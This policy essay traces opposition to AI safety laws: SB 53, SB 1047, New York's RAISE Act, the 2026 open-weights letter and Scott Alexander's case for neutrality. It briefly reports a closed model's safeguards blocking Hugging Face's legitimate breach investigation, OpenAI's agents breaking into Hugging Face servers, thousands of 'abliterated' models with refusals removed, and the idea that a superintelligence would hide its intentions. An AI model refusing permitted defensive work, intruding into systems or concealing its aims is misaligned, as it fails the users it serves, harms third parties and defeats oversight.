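Two details could still affect open releases. If a company promises in its framework not to publish a model with certain dangerous abilities, the Attorney General can penalise it for breaking that promise. The company writes the framework, though, so it could promise less. The law also counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it injures or kills someone. Open-weight licences often prohibit some uses, so a developer might have to report a fatal case in which someone modified its model in breach of the licence. It would have to report the incident only after discovering it, which is far easier than monitoring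 every copy.

The law also improves on the usual marginal-risk test. A model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier model already gave it.

Safety advocates gave up a lot to get SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer can disclose such a risk and still publish the weights if its framework permits it.

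### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed the organisations that had taken a formal position on the bill by 9 September. Two sponsors of SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), also sponsored this bill, along with the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047, was neither a sponsor nor a listed supporter. The supporters included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, several unions and the University of California.

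The University of California's support for SB 53 contrasts with 2024, when faculty and students at seven of its campuses signed a statement against SB 1047. But the university's administration doesn't speak for its computer scientists, and it had its own reason to support SB 53. The bill revived the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with the university as the preferred site.

All eight listed opponents were business groups, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. As in 2024, some of the opposition was to an outdated version of the bill. The analysis quoted a letter in which the Chamber of Progress attacked the bill for using a $100 million compute-cost threshold, which was not in the September text. The group also warned of heavy burdens on start-ups, although the safety frameworks it objected to were compulsory only for companies with more than $500 million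 in revenue.

The open-source groups were much quieter about SB 53 than they had been about SB 1047 in 2024. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had written to Wiener together about SB 1047, and the AI Alliance had campaigned against it, but none of the four was on either list for SB 53. They may have found the new bill acceptable, or not important enough to spend time on. The lists cover organisations, so they don't show what Howard, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and other individual critics thought.

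Companies also put up less opposition. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July 2025 to ask for their views, and most stayed neutral, according to a Project Liberty newsletter. Anthropic supported the bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that technology companies were still pushing back, but more quietly than before. It quoted Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 and since worked at the White House, as forecasting a roughly 75 per cent chance that Newsom would sign.

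The disclosure duties themselves seem to have lost the bill some support. In May the Senate passed an early version without them by 37 votes to 0. In September, with the duties added, the vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in the same year, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill went to Governor Kathy Hochul after a vote on 12 June 2025, and the AI Alliance urged people to oppose it.

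| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | The same, or copies distilled from one for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful, with disclosure |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
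| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million |
| AI Alliance | Opposed | Opposed | On neither list |

The AI Alliance objected mainly to the ban on releases with an "unreasonable risk". It argued that a developer that publishes its weights can't foresee or control what other people do with them, so the developer could not know in advance whether it was complying. The alliance also argued that the developer of an open model would have to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, and called this impossible. It added that nobody could monitor downloaded weights closely enough to report unauthorised use within 72 hours.

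These are largely the same objections it made to SB 1047. They are reasonable up to a point, though a standard of unreasonable risk doesn't require a developer to foresee everything. Other parts of its case were weaker. The alliance said the law wouldn't apply to developers based abroad, but it summarized the act as covering any frontier model deployed in New York. A foreign developer could avoid the law by spending less on training, but so could an American one. The alliance also thought the exemption for university research was of limited use, because most advances come from industry laboratories that collaborate with universities.

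According to a separate summary of its letter to legislators, the AI Alliance also called training compute an outdated basis for regulation. The alliance did not register opposition to SB 53, which used the same 10²⁶ figure, so the compute threshold was probably not its main objection. The two bills differed much more in what they required after a release.

The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that a bill's design affects opposition to it. The alliance faced both bills in the same year, under the same federal government and with the same models on the market. It campaigned against the bill that restricted releases and was not listed as an opponent of the one that didn't. The difference could have other causes, since IBM, a founder of the alliance, has its headquarters in New York, and an organisation with limited staff may have had to choose one bill to oppose. Still, this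 is better evidence than the comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 alone.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, kept the 72-hour deadline, and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They also removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, which left the law close to SB 53. The amendments met the alliance's central objection, but companies had also lobbied Hochul, so the changes can't be credited to open-source groups alone. Illinois has since passed its own law, and *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, counts it with California's and New York's as the three strongest in the country.

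### Other reasons for the quieter reception

Federal politics had changed by the time SB 53 passed. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* noted that the working group published its report while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which companies including OpenAI supported. A company that hopes Congress will override every state AI law has less reason to fight one in California. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, some companies may have decided that a mild Californian law was the best they would get and a tolerable model for a national one. Both effects would have made SB 53 seem more popular than it would have been on its text alone.

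AI models had also improved. A researcher who thought AI-assisted biological attacks were science fiction in the summer of 2024 had more evidence to consider a year later, and might have objected less to any law on the subject, including SB 1047.

Chinese competition, by contrast, probably gave open-source groups more reason to oppose regulation. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, any restriction on American open weights risked leaving developers with Chinese ones. The groups still did not oppose SB 53, which is some evidence for the design explanation.

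The effect of the consultation is the hardest to separate from the effect of the text. Newsom put some of SB 1047's best-known critics in charge of the principles, Wiener then wrote a bill that cited their report, and people seldom campaign against their own recommendations. The same bill might have had a worse reception if only safety organisations had written it, and SB 1047 might have had a better one if Li and Gonzalez had helped to plan it. Nobody knows whether the narrow duties or the early involvement of critics mattered more, so safety advocates who want to repeat the result would be wise to copy both.

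SB 53 also required little of large companies that they weren't already doing. According to its text, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks of this kind. This overlap was part of the law's design, but it makes the quiet reception weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a narrow law that stopped someone from releasing a model.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

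The opposition returned in July 2026 over a threat to open releases, this time from the federal government. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly for national security reasons and partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones.

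Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued against prohibition. They wrote that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They asked the government to pay for computing and shared datasets, to avoid "premature restrictions", and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

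Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had led the campaign against SB 1047, were among the first signatories, as were Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and EleutherAI signed too. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names. Nearly all were companies and none was a university, so the letter doesn't measure academic opinion. Many of the companies had an obvious interest in free models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them.

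The open-source developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits justified by "safety" concerns. So the alliance of investors, large companies and open-source groups formed again without safety advocates having proposed a bill. This weakens the theory that advocates created the opposition, but the earlier disputes may have made the opposition easier to organise.

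Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

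Amodei agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he didn't think they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where he thought a defence might take years. Howard had not worked through that case in his 2023 essay.

An incident that month supported the letter's argument, at least for cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. But anyone can use open-weight models with the same freedom. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face's site under the search term "abliterated",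 which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

Compulsory testing is less restrictive than a ban, but it raises the same difficulty as SB 1047 when a model fails, because a developer can add safeguards to a service it runs much more easily than to published weights. Amodei mentioned research on one possible method of making open weights safer, and said that testing should decide the matter. If the method does not work, his rule would stop some open releases that the letter's signatories want to protect.

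Opponents noticed the resemblance to licensing. In August, after another post by Amodei, the investor David Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

### Scott Alexander's case for staying out of it

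Some supporters of open weights suspected that safety advocates were behind the threat of restrictions. In an August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander said this inference was reasonable but wrong, because most safety organisations had stayed neutral. He was also neutral and thought the organisations should remain so.

His reasoning was mostly about timing. He argued that governments rarely pay to prevent a disaster but react strongly after one, so he would save his effort for dangers where the first disaster could leave no chance to respond. He put a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, since such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thought criminals with open models would probably start small, and predicted that a billion-dollar hack or a few deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would frighten governments into acting long before anyone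 could wipe out a town.

Alexander also thought that supporters of open weights were numerous and sincerely convinced, and that fighting them in advance would use up all of the safety movement's "political capital and goodwill and still fail". His position goes a little further than Ngo's advice two years earlier to leave open source mostly alone. Alexander still wanted advocates to support good policies that happened to harm open weights, provided they admitted the harm.

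The plan depends on the first serious attack being small. Alexander acknowledged that there might be no attempted bioterrorist attack during the short period when models help only a little, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast. He expected hacking to alarm governments first. He said less about the difficulty that a ban passed after an attack would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. He relied on the best closed models staying about six months ahead and helping defenders. Six months may be long enough to repair software, but it is a short time to vaccinate a population.

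His claim about neutrality is harder to assess. He admitted that he might not be up to date, asked readers for counterexamples, and quoted no statements from the organisations themselves. None of the three groups that sponsored SB 53 signed the July letter, and neither did the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute. Their absence is consistent with either neutrality or quiet opposition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cap the training of open and closed models alike. This matches Alexander's description of groups that accept harm to open weights as a side effect, though developers who lost the next generation of open models might not consider that neutral.

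Some open-weight supporters still assumed that safety advocates were responsible for the threat, even though California's sponsors had by then passed a law that left open releases alone, and Alexander knew of no safety group that had made restricting open weights central to its campaigning. Narrowing the law seems to have reduced opposition to it without doing much to change what those supporters believed about its backers.
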